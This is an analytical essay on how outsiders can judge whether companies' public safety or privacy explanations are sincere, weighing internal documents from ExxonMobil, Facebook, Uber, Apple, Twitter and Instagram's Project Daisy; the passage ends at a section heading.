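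In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court had an unusually full set of documents to examine. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The government eventually agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

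About a week after taking office, Ross began working to add the question, and the Court found no hint that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly, and its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department. The Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

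The Court held that Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to his department. It reached this conclusion without learning why he had wanted the question. The trial court had found only that his reasons were unrelated to the Act. So outsiders can sometimes show that a stated reason isn't the real one without discovering what the real one is.

The Supreme Court was much more tolerant of omitted reasons. It said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency may also have had unstated ones, and that an official may arrive with a preferred policy and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, still thought the majority had gone too far, objecting that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

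The ruling rests on federal agencies' duty to explain themselves, which companies don't generally have, but similar evidence could turn up in a company's files. The most useful clue may be a refusal to discuss alternatives, like the Justice Department's, because people who sincerely want something usually take an interest in other ways of getting it. If a company says it added a feature "to protect teenagers" but showed no interest in whether something else would protect them better, outsiders have a reason to doubt that explanation.

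### What finding a damaging document is worth

The Court could read thousands of pages about one decision, but the public more often gets a few documents that somebody picked out because they look bad. The more often such documents would turn up even if the company had told the truth, the less one of them proves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies give a substituted reason for 300 of every 1,000 safety decisions, and that investigators make a modest search of the records of each decision. They find a damaging document for 60% of the 300 decisions with a substituted reason, which is 180 decisions. They also find one for 15% of the other 700, which is 105 decisions, because somebody wrote something careless or cynical that had no bearing on the outcome. Of the 285 decisions with a damaging document, 180 had a substituted reason, or about 63%.

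Now suppose the investigators search millions of pages for each decision and find a damaging document in 95% of the cases with a substituted reason, but also in 70% of those without one.

| | Modest search | Search of millions of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging document found, reason substituted | 180 | 285 |
| Damaging document found, reason not substituted | 105 | 490 |
| Chance of a substituted reason if they find one | 63% | 37% |
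| Chance of a substituted reason if they find none | 17% | 7% |

After the huge search, a damaging document raises the probability of a substituted reason only from 30% to about 37%, because almost any large company's files contain an email that looks terrible in court. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 7% after the huge search, compared with 17% after the modest one. But plaintiffs don't announce that they searched four million pages and found nothing, so the public rarely hears about this evidence.

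The starting estimate of how often companies substitute reasons matters as much as the search. If they did so in 10% of decisions, a damaging document from the modest search would raise the probability that the company did so in this case to about 31%. If they did so in half of all decisions, it would raise it to 80%. Two people who disagree about how honest companies generally are can therefore read the same document and reasonably reach different conclusions.

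A second damaging document adds to the evidence if it is independent of the first. In the modest search, two independent documents would raise the probability from 30% to about 87%. Two emails in which colleagues repeat the same rumour are little more evidence than one.

A large search weakens vague evidence much more than specific evidence. "Kill it" could appear in the files of many companies that withdrew a product for honest reasons. Few of those files would contain an order from the chief executive to find a safety argument for a withdrawal she had already decided on, even if they ran to millions of pages.

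### "Taken out of context"

Companies often respond to a leaked or unsealed document by saying that critics have taken it out of context. Sometimes they mean that the rest of the document changes the meaning of the quotation, which can be true. A 1982 briefing at the oil company Exxon stated that "there is currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but it also gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. Quoting either statement alone gives a false picture of what the writers thought. Anyone with the full text can settle such a dispute in a few minutes.

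At other times the company means that its other documents support the opposite conclusion. Outsiders usually can't check this without the documents, so the company should get more credit for the objection if it publishes them or shows them to a jury, as Meta's lawyer did in Oakland with the well-being team's email. TikTok made the objection about passages it had asked Kentucky to black out. Without the documents, the objection shouldn't reassure anyone much. But a refusal to publish doesn't prove that the missing context would hurt the company, which may have good reasons for confidentiality, such as trade secrets or the privacy of its staff.

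TikTok also called the documents outdated. That is a poor objection when the question is why the company made a past decision, because readers should want documents from that time. It is a fair objection to a claim about how the company behaves now.

### A systematic comparison: ExxonMobil and climate change

When ExxonMobil was accused of misleading the public about climate change, it published some of its internal documents, most of which journalists had already released. It said its accusers had "deliberately cherry-picked statements" and challenged readers to read all the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted that challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

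The two Harvard researchers collected 187 documents. They compared the company's internal documents and its scientific and other publications with its "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, in the New York Times. For each document, they recorded whether the writers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, cast doubt on that claim, did both, or took no position. They used similar categories for whether climate change is serious and whether it can be solved.

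| Type of document | Number | Number taking a position on whether it is real and human-caused | Share of those that only acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers and similar | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt.

The 80% figure for internal documents depends on which doubts Supran and Oreskes counted. They disregarded doubts expressed up to 1990 that warming was real, and doubts expressed up to 1995 that humans caused it, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. This makes Exxon's staff look more certain than they were and widens the contrast with the advertisements, even though it sounds generous to the company. With the early doubts included, only 17% of the internal documents simply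 acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61% both acknowledge and doubt it, and 22% only doubt it. The contrast with the advertisements remains but is smaller.

All but two of the internal documents predate the panel's 1990 report, while the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004. The study therefore has little evidence of what managers were telling one another when they bought most of the advertisements. The scientific papers cover the later years better, and those from the late 1990s and early 2000s contradicted advertisements from the same years. The papers were public, but few people outside the field read them, while the advertisements reached millions.

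Supran and Oreskes also found that part of the company's defence was accurate. Its scientists' work had been consistent with mainstream climate science, and the company had contributed to that research without suppressing it. Their criticism was of what the company told the general public.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said activists had paid for and written it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a philanthropy, was one of the study's funders. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reported that Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made more specific objections in the journal that had published the study. InsideClimate News had itself published many of the internal documents, so it was not a neutral observer. Swarup argued that the researchers had looked at a tiny share of the advertorials, and that the campaign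 group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" that share. He also said the researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal research, although the two companies did not merge until 1999.

The point about the merger is serious, because two separate companies that disagree have not necessarily deceived anyone. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a 1983 Mobil report. The report stressed the scientific uncertainty, but also warned that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil's later statements can also be compared with each other. In 1995 it helped write an industry group's primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, and two years later a Mobil advertisement called the science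 "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

As for the small share of advertorials, most of them were about other subjects. Supran and Oreskes nevertheless searched for more and examined 1,448 advertisements. Their addendum reported that 72% of those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position expressed doubt, down from 81% in the original study. Over all years, the share was 51%. They said this reinforced their conclusion. It does for the original period, but the drop to 51% shows how much the result depends on which years are included.

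ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study. She objected that the 187 documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample, according to InsideSources. She also complained that the people classifying them knew the study's purpose and had already made up their minds. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reported that she cited a tweet in which Oreskes wrote "Of course they did!" in answer to whether Exxon misled the public.

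Neuendorf's criticisms have merit, whoever paid for them. The two researchers independently classified 36 of the documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases, but people who share a view of a company may also share a bias. Their best answer is that others can check the work. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they pointed to 121 pages of supporting material, with quotations for every document. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) used software to compare the wording of 180 documents, a method that relies less on readers' judgement. They again found that the company emphasised some subjects in public and avoided others.

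ExxonMobil itself put forward 22 of the 32 internal documents and most of the scientific papers, so the sample, though not random, did not come only from the company's critics. A sample that both sides helped to choose is better than one chosen by the plaintiffs, but it may still leave out whatever neither side wanted to publish.

The percentages, which concern what the company said and knew about the climate, are evidence of factual misstatement but don't show why it ran the advertisements. To infer its reasons, Supran and Oreskes relied on a few documents, including a 1978 memo on the "great public relations value" of climate research and a 1988–89 communications plan to "emphasize the uncertainty". The same questions about authorship, timing and influence apply to these documents as to the voice-cloning email.

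### Is there such a sample for technology companies?

None of the large public collections of technology-company documents is a representative sample of a company's decisions. Haugen, Six4Three's lawyers and the plaintiffs in the cases that the Knight-Georgetown Institute studied all chose documents for their own purposes. A researcher could classify the documents in any of these collections as carefully as Supran and Oreskes classified theirs, but the percentages would describe the collection and might be very inaccurate for the company as a whole.

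To find out how often a company's explanations match its reasons, a researcher would need to start from the explanations. She could list every safety announcement the company made over five years, draw fifty at random, and read the full internal record behind each one, whether or not it contained anything embarrassing. Her results would include decisions in which the company's public and internal reasons agreed, and would replace the invented 30% in the example with a measured figure. She would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand its records.

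## Decisions announced as safety or privacy measures

Nobody has drawn such a sample, so outsiders can only compare individual decisions, most of which attracted attention because somebody thought the company's explanation was false. Facebook, Uber, Apple and Twitter each told the public that a disputed decision would protect people's safety or privacy. The evidence about why they made those decisions ranges from a few interviews to thousands of documents that a judge forced a company to hand over.

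### Facebook cuts off outside apps

Until 2014, an app that someone installed through Facebook could ask for data about that person's friends, often without the friends' knowledge. On 30 April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop this, saying that people were often surprised to learn that a friend had shared their information with an app. It also introduced a new version of Facebook Login, the system for signing in to other apps with a Facebook account, which let people choose item by item what they shared. The restriction on friends' data applied to new apps immediately and to existing apps in the spring of 2015, after they had a year to adapt.

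The change did protect privacy. In 2013 a researcher had collected data on as many as 87 million people through a personality quiz that about 270,000 had installed, and had passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Under the new rules, a similar app could have collected little about anyone who hadn't installed it.

The internal record comes from documents leaked from Six4Three's lawsuit. Facebook called the project PS12N internally, short for "platform simplification". It began well before the announcement, and SiliconANGLE's *Facebook allegedly shut down access to its user data to thwart competitors* (2019) dates the first cuts to 2012. Executives sorted app developers into existing competitors, possible future competitors, and those whose business suited Facebook's own.

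Developers in the last of these groups could get their access back only if they bought mobile advertising from Facebook or gave it data about their own users, according to *Facebook executives planned 'switcharoo' on data policy change*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The contracts were called "Private Extended API Agreements". (An API is the channel through which one program requests data from another.) Digital Trends' *Documents show Facebook used user data as bargaining chip against competitors* reports that Facebook gave Amazon access as a reward for its spending on advertisements and refused it to MessageMe, a messaging app that it saw as a competitor.

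Thousands of developers were already losing access when the executives decided to make the policy public. They chose to attach what they called the "bad stuff" of PS12N to the unrelated login update. One executive wrote that a narrative about "quality and the user experience" could provide "a good umbrella to fold in some of the API deprecations", meaning the withdrawal of data. In February 2014 another asked colleagues to review the "Switcharoo Plan", which would let them "tell a story that makes sense".

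These emails are good evidence about the announcement because the people planning it wrote them beforehand. The emails describe choosing an explanation for cuts that Facebook had already decided to make, so the public rationale was at least partly an after-the-fact reason. They are less clear about why Facebook wanted the cuts. "Bad stuff" probably meant bad news for developers, and a company can look for a gentle way to announce bad news without making up its reasons.

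The exceptions reveal more about Facebook's motives. An app owner's purchase of advertisements does nothing to protect people who never installed the app but whose birthdays and photographs it collects. A company acting only for privacy would also have had no reason to sort developers by whether they competed with it. An email that the British Parliament published in December 2018 also suggests that privacy wasn't the leadership's main concern. In it, Zuckerberg wrote in October 2012 that he was sceptical about the strategic risk of data leaking, because he could think of no case in which data had leaked between developers and caused Facebook a real problem.

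Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) defends the 2014 and 2015 changes on the grounds that they stopped people from giving their friends' information to developers like Six4Three. It describes the exceptions as short-term extensions that kept apps working while developers updated them. Facebook told Congress that year that it had given about 60 companies extra time, usually six months. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that some developers had kept access to friends' data until June 2018. If so, users who believed the 2014 announcement were also misled about the facts. Facebook settled the case, which also covered many other matters, for $5 billion in 2019 without admitting the allegations.

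Facebook's complaint that Six4Three cherry-picked the papers matters because requests about developers' access to data would have brought in the emails of staff who negotiated with developers, and perhaps few from staff who handled users' privacy complaints. The NBC News reporters who read the whole set found that privacy rarely came up, and then mostly as a matter of public relations. That is strong evidence about the people whose emails they read. Computer Weekly's *How Facebook’s ‘Switcheroo’ plan concealed scheme to kill popular apps* calls privacy a "cover story". That description fits the exceptions well, but the documents can't fully support it for the general rule, because a company could want both to keep data from its rivals and to stop strangers' apps from collecting it.

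### Uber's Safe Rides Fee

In April 2014 Uber added $1 to each trip on UberX, its cheaper service, and called it the Safe Rides Fee. Uber's *What is the Safe Rides Fee?* told riders that the money "supports continued efforts to ensure the safest possible platform", and listed background checks, vehicle checks, driver safety education and development of in-app safety features. Engadget's *Safe Rides Fee* reported that the list also included insurance at launch, and that Uber had already been doing these things and paying for them itself.

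Five years later, the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac gave a different explanation in *Super Pumped*, his book about Uber. He wrote that the fee "was devised primarily to add $1 of pure margin to each trip", according to employees who had worked on it. Isaac says the fee raised nearly $500 million (Business Insider, *Uber made nearly $500 million from a 'safe rides fee'*). He also found that Uber never set any of the money aside for safety, and that its safety training for drivers at the time amounted to a video (TaxiPoint, *Uber rake in half a billion dollars from questionable ride-safe surcharge*, 2019).

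A separate fee was "pure margin" because Uber didn't share it with drivers. Uber usually kept about a fifth of each fare and the driver got the rest, so raising fares by a dollar would have brought the company about 20 cents, while a one-dollar fee brought in the whole dollar.

Uber's account and Isaac's can both be true. If Uber was already paying for background checks and insurance, a new fee that "supports" them adds as much to its profit as a fee with no stated purpose. According to TaxiPoint, Isaac himself describes the fee as a response to the rising cost of insurance and background checks. Almost every word of Uber's help page is therefore defensible, but riders would reasonably have understood from the fee's name that their dollar paid for safety they would not otherwise have had. If Isaac is right, that impression was false and the people who designed the fee knew it, so the page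 is a good example of paltering. The desire for more revenue was at least an omitted reason, and if that desire alone was enough to produce the fee, safety was a substituted one.

The evidence for Uber's motive is the thinnest of the four cases. It consists of what several people who worked on the project told a reporter years later, as Gizmodo's *Former Uber Employee Says ‘Safe Rides Fee’ Was the Rip-Off* also makes clear. Their involvement makes them more credible, but readers don't know who most of them were, whether any of them could have stopped the fee, or on what terms they left Uber. No email or slide about the fee's purpose has come out to confirm their memories. Isaac's "primarily" also leaves room for other reasons. But the account fits what outsiders could observe in 2014, when Uber added a charge for services it already provided.

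Riders had sued over the fee long before the book. They argued that Uber's background checks were not the "industry-leading" process it advertised, partly because it didn't fingerprint drivers, and that the fee was therefore misleading. In February 2016 Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million to about 25 million riders, a little over a dollar each, roughly the price of one fee. It also agreed to rename the charge a booking fee and to stop calling its checks "industry-leading". The judge refused to approve that settlement, and a later one raised the payment to $32.5 million. Uber admitted no wrongdoing. It said that no form of transport could be completely safe and that it wanted to describe its safety measures precisely.

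The settlement does not confirm Isaac's story, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. The riders accused Uber of misstating how good its background checks were, and a company could run poor checks while sincerely charging a dollar to pay for them.

### Apple's warning screens

In September 2021, in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let apps include buttons and links that send users elsewhere to pay. Apple had required apps to sell digital goods through its payment system, usually taking 15% to 30% of each sale, and had barred them from telling users about lower prices on the web.

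Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one. It had never before charged a commission on purchases outside apps. It also limited where the links could appear and how they could look. Each time a user tapped one, Apple displayed a full-screen warning that they were "about to go to an external website" and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases made there.

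Apple told the court that its limits on where links could appear protected users from "security risks". At a hearing in May 2024, Gonzalez Rogers began to suspect that Apple had come up with its reasons for the courtroom, and ordered it to hand over every document about how it had decided to comply. Apple's lawyers reviewed 1.5 million documents. They first claimed privilege over more than a third of the relevant ones, then withdrew about 42% of those claims. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt. Her order, reprinted as an appendix to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), compares the reasons Apple gave in court with its internal documents.

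| Apple's rule | Reason Apple gave | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Apps could not put the link on a page that sold goods through Apple's system | Protection from fraud | No document from the time mentioned this concern, and Apple had to approve every link anyway. |
| A full-screen warning appeared at every tap | Users should have the facts before they decide | A member of the design team wrote that "external website" "sounds scary, so execs will love it". |
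| Links could not carry data that identified the user, who therefore might have to log in again | Privacy and security | Apple let apps use such links for other purposes, and knew that extra steps made customers give up. |
| Video and news apps that used links lost their special 15% commission rate | A "high bar of user experience" | An earlier presentation had listed keeping those developers on Apple's payment system as a benefit. A finance manager called the argument "weak". |
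| Apple took 27% of linked purchases | The value of its technology to developers, as a consultants' study estimated it | Executives chose the rate in July 2023. The study was dated January 2024. |

The remark about scary wording is the most quoted evidence, but not the best. Rafael Onak, who sent it in November 2021, managed the writing of on-screen text and didn't decide whether to have a warning. He testified that designers use "scary" as a term of art for getting a user's attention. Gonzalez Rogers didn't believe him, since one of his colleagues had suggested a way to make the text "even worse" and another had replied "ooh - keep going". Even so, the chat mainly shows what junior staff thought would please their bosses.

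The executives' own part in the warning screen is harder to interpret. In June 2023 Tim Cook, then the chief executive, asked for the warning to mention that Apple's privacy and security standards don't apply on the web. That statement is true, and the request is consistent with either concern for privacy or a wish to put users off.

Apple's treatment of other apps helps to decide between the two explanations, because Apple used its largest warning where it stood to lose commission. An app that sold physical goods could send customers to an outside payment system without any warning, although typing in a card number to buy shoes carries much the same risk as typing it in to buy a game. When an app asks to track someone's activity across other companies' apps and websites, which is plainly a privacy matter, Apple's message fills less than half the screen.

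In May 2023, staff presented Apple's executives with two plans. One charged no commission but restricted the links, and could cost Apple hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The other charged 27% and left the links largely unrestricted, at a likely cost of tens of millions. Apple's final policy combined the 27% commission with the restrictions from the first plan. Its staff knew that card processing would cost developers more than the three percentage points they saved on commission, so every linked sale would leave them worse off. They also calculated what share of customers would have to abandon their purchases partway through before developers lost money by using links. When the judge asked Matthew Fischer, who ran the App Store, for any reason to forbid normal-looking buttons other than to stifle competition, he couldn't think of one.

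Executives at the company disagreed about whether to charge a commission. Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the original trial, doubted that the court's order allowed one and wrote that "clearly I am not on team commission/fee". Luca Maestri, the finance chief, wanted a commission. Cook made the decision on 5 July 2023.

Alex Roman, Apple's vice-president of finance, had sworn that Apple did not decide on a 27% commission until 16 January 2024, the day it announced the policy. Other employees had told the court that the commission was based on a study. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Roman "outright lied under oath", that Apple had adopted the lie by failing to correct it, and that its reliance on the study was a "sham". She asked federal prosecutors to consider charges of criminal contempt.

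In Apple's favour, the study was not purely an afterthought. Apple hired the consultants in the spring of 2023, and the presentation for the July meeting mentions a report from them. But no other material the executives used in the weeks before the meeting refers to the study, and the appeals court saw no clear error in the finding that the study had played no material part.

The Daily Journal's *Judge bars Apple from taking fees on out of app purchases* reported that Apple strongly disagreed with the ruling but would comply while it appealed. On appeal, Apple argued that the judge had unfairly impugned its motives and punished it for choosing the option it thought best for its business and shareholders. This is a reasonable defence of wanting the money, but it doesn't explain why Apple told the court that the reason was security.

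In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding, but ruled that Gonzalez Rogers had gone too far in banning every commission on linked purchases. Apple was "entitled to some compensation" for its intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case and will do so on 11 January 2027, according to its public log of the filings, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). In August, Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the lower court's proceedings.

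The Supreme Court will consider only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the conduct in question. Apple points out that the 2021 order doesn't mention commissions. If Apple wins, the contempt ruling may be overturned, but the Court has not agreed to review the findings on whether Apple's witnesses told the truth and whether security was a pretext. Those findings are the strongest evidence of substituted and after-the-fact reasons in any of the four cases, because they rest on documents from the time and cross-examination, and Apple had a chance to respond.

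### Twitter blocks the New York Post

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published a story about Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The story relied on emails that the Post said came from a laptop left at a repair shop in Delaware. Twitter stopped users from posting links to the story, even in private messages, and locked the Post's account. Twitter said that images in the article showed private details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and that the material broke its rule against distributing hacked documents. The rule allowed journalists to write about a hack if they didn't reproduce or link to what the hackers took.

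Within two days, Twitter narrowed the rule and allowed the links, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that blocking them had been wrong. Twitter kept the Post's account locked until the end of the month because the paper refused to delete its original posts.

Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists Elon Musk had chosen, published the internal messages on Twitter in December 2022, in the first of the "Twitter Files". They seem to date from the hours after the block. Trenton Kennedy, in communications, wrote that he was "struggling to understand the policy basis" for it. Brandon Borrman, a more senior colleague, asked, "Can we truthfully claim that this is part of the policy?" Jim Baker, a company lawyer, replied that Twitter needed more facts but could reasonably assume that the materials might have been hacked, and that "caution is warranted". Yoel Roth, who led the site integrity team,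 wrote that the basis was the hacked-materials rule, although the facts were unclear. He cited "SEVERE risks" and the "lessons of 2016", the year in which Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails and had them published before the election.

Borrman, a spokesman, was asking whether he could truthfully repeat Twitter's explanation for the block. He had not been among the people who ordered it, and a conscientious press officer should ask that question, so the question alone does not prove that Twitter had substituted a different reason for its real one. The answers from Baker and Roth are more informative because they gave in private the same reason that Twitter gave in public, but with much less certainty. Twitter told the public that there had been a violation, while the lawyer's position inside the company was that the documents might have been hacked and that nobody yet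 knew.

Twitter's announcement left out its doubt about whether the documents were stolen. Far fewer people would have accepted the decision if Twitter had said it was blocking a newspaper's story because its documents might be stolen. Taibbi also quoted a former employee who called hacking "the excuse" and said that almost everyone realised within hours that it wouldn't hold up. On that account, the rationale was no longer sincere by the evening. The source was anonymous, and Taibbi published nothing from the discussion that led to the block.

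Readers can easily mistake an explanation of a decision for the writer's own opinion, as with Roth's message. In November 2022, before the messages came out, he told the journalist Kara Swisher that the story had looked to him like a hack-and-leak operation, but that the evidence had not persuaded him to remove it. If his account is accurate, he was telling colleagues the basis for a decision he disagreed with.

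Three former executives testified under oath to a House of Representatives committee in February 2023. Vijaya Gadde, the former chief legal officer, said that the images looked as though they might have come from a hack, that Twitter had applied its 2018 rule on hacked material, and that it had changed course within about a day. Roth called the decision a mistake and said Twitter had made it to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2016. Baker defended his advice to be cautious. All three had reputations to protect, but Roth had already given a similar account in a sworn statement to the Federal Election Commission in December 2020, when he could not have expected anyone to publish the messages. In that statement, he said federal agencies had told him for months to expect hacked material shortly before the election.

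Many Republicans believe that Twitter blocked the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden to help Joe Biden win. In October 2020, Senator Ted Cruz put the best argument for this to Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive. Twitter had left up a New York Times story about Donald Trump's tax records, which the newspaper had obtained from people it did not name. Courts use comparisons like this to expose pretexts. Dorsey answered that the Times had described the documents while the Post had reproduced them, which was a real difference under Twitter's written rule. That doesn't settle the matter, because a company that favors one side can find a rule that happens to distinguish two cases.

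The extracts Taibbi published contain no message in which anyone proposes blocking the story to help Biden, even though Musk had an interest in embarrassing his predecessors. That is better evidence against the political explanation. People who share a political outlook may not need to write such a thing, however. Their politics may also have made them quicker to suspect a hack, but that would be a bias in how they judged the evidence and would not mean they had invented the worry.

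The worry about a hack appears to have been unfounded, since nobody has produced evidence of one. News organisations later authenticated some of the emails, and in 2024 federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence in a criminal trial of Hunter Biden. The stated rationale was still honest if Twitter's staff believed it at the time.

### Was safety or privacy ever a real reason?

All four decisions were controversial, and critics have called the official reason for each an excuse. That charge is most doubtful in Twitter's case. If its staff had known on 14 October that nobody had hacked the emails, its rule against hacked material would not have applied, and it is very unlikely that they would have blocked the story just because it showed a few email addresses. They probably blocked it at least partly, and perhaps mainly, because they feared the emails had been hacked.

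Privacy probably explains some parts of Facebook's decision better than others. It may have helped to bring about the general rule against collecting friends' data. Users had complained, and Facebook also had a legal motive, because in 2012 it had accepted an FTC order settling charges that it misled users about how much their apps could see. But privacy cannot explain the paid exceptions or why executives asked whether an app was a competitor. If Facebook had not cared about privacy in 2013, it might still have cut off its rivals, but it would have had less reason to cut off thousands of small developers who posed no threat.

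Apple's concern about outside payments has a factual basis, since some websites do steal card details. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Apple could show users a neutral message saying that they were leaving for another company's site. A concern for security would have led Apple to roughly that kind of small notice. Apple needed some further reason for the larger warning and the rules on where links could go, and the files contain a great deal about revenue. They apparently contain nothing from the time about the fraud risk that Apple described in court. That absence matters a lot because Apple had the strongest interest in finding such a document and searched 1.5 million documents.

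Uber spent money on background checks and insurance, perhaps partly out of concern for riders. Charging the fee was a separate decision. After the lawsuit, Uber dropped the word "safe" from the fee's name and kept collecting it as a booking fee.

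## Safety features judged by publicity and revenue

Uber's former employees had to explain from memory why the company charged its fee. Product teams often leave better evidence because they write down how they will judge a feature. A *success measure* is the number they hope the feature will change, and a *launch condition* is a limit the feature must not exceed, such as a maximum loss of revenue. When a company announces a feature as protection for users, these internal measures and limits can help outsiders work out what the company wanted.

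If a team says it wants to reduce bullying and then measures newspaper coverage, coverage was probably at least part of its aim. A launch condition, such as losing no more than 1% of revenue, is weaker evidence of the aim, because a team can sincerely want to reduce bullying while working under a limit set by its bosses. The limit does show how much the company will give up for safety, and it often determines what the finished feature looks like.

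Large apps record revenue and usage for almost every change they test, so a revenue figure in a safety team's report matters only when someone proposes stopping the feature because of it.

### Project Daisy

In April 2019, Instagram announced that it would test hiding a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Staff called the plan Project Daisy. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Mosseri said in November that the idea was to "depressurize Instagram" and that it was "really focused on young people". At a conference that month, he promised that Instagram would "make decisions that hurt the business" if they were good for people's well-being. Several states later quoted the promise in a complaint against Meta that HackerNoon republished.

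Instagram had reason to think that likes worried teenagers. In its own research, 70% of the teenagers who had abandoned a post said they had felt anxious or stressed about whether to post. But according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, Haugen's documents show that Daisy was also meant to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its "reputation and positioning".

From 14 November to 25 December 2019, Instagram hid like counts for 12% of its monthly users. Revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on advertisements fell by about 0.9%. People also gave fewer likes and comments and spent about 0.3% less time on the app, though teenagers' time didn't fall measurably. One person in the user research suggested a possible cause, saying he would scroll past a meme with no like count but might stop to read one with a hundred thousand likes.

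Facebook ran its own test of hiding likes in Australia. Revenue fell by 0.23%, plus or minus 2.29 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The range runs from a loss of about 2.5% to a gain of about 2%, so the loss could have been bigger than Instagram's. Ad views and ad clicks did fall significantly.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram and dropping it on Facebook. They admitted that their findings did not strongly support a launch and called the decision "a judgment call". They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" as a reason to launch. The launch plan included steps to "ensure credit ladders up to the Facebook company".

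If the researchers had cared mainly about revenue, they would probably have recommended the reverse, since the clear loss was on Instagram. Their reason for dropping Daisy on Facebook was that likes were "not a top concern for people" there. Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and older people seldom worried about likes. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* criticises this reasoning because teenagers had responded similarly on both platforms, so the company was basing a decision that affected them on adults' lack of concern.

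Instagram planned to launch Daisy on 3 March 2020 but didn't. According to a later internal document, the company could either launch it with more research and some adjustments or block the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. A former employee said nothing with such implications for advertising revenue would pass without approval from senior executives, "namely Mark".

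Instagram finally launched Daisy in May 2021, as an option that users had to switch on. In *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (2021), Meta promised to add the same option to Facebook within weeks, although the researchers had recommended dropping the project there.

### Did hiding likes help teenagers?

At the launch, Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had changed how people felt much less than Instagram had expected. That September, the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that employees had told Zuckerberg the same thing and had written on a 2020 slide, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Yet *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* concludes that Daisy, the project to hide likes, had "positive effects" on teenagers' well-being.

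The survey results in its appendix explain the disagreement. In the seventh week, Instagram surveyed about 2,700 younger users who could see other people's like counts and about 2,800 who couldn't. These were their average scores.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
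| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding other people's counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

The first row supports the Journal, and answers to questions about feeling connected and spending time meaningfully did not improve either. The second and third rows show that younger users thought about likes slightly less. The claim that teenagers saw "positive impacts on themselves" appears to be based on the last row, which records opinions of the feature. People who had tried it liked the idea more, which is encouraging, but that doesn't measure whether they felt better.

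Whether Daisy improved well-being therefore depends partly on whether comparing yourself with others less is an improvement in itself. According to *Massachusetts v. Meta*, a complaint in which the state accuses the company of deceiving young users, Meta's researchers called a reduction in negative comparison "a measure of well-being in and of itself". A later internal study found that Daisy had reduced negative comparison by 2%. The question about people's feeds could also have missed a benefit to those who post. One participant was delighted that nobody else would notice when a post "flopped".

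Daisy probably made teenagers a little less preoccupied with likes, but there is no good evidence that it made them happier. Massachusetts accuses Meta of lying when the company said Daisy was less effective than hoped. The survey makes that accusation look weak, since employees told Zuckerberg much the same in private. But some colleagues were more enthusiastic. The complaint quotes one who called Daisy a rare change that could improve well-being for "almost everyone that uses our products".

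### A choice that few people made

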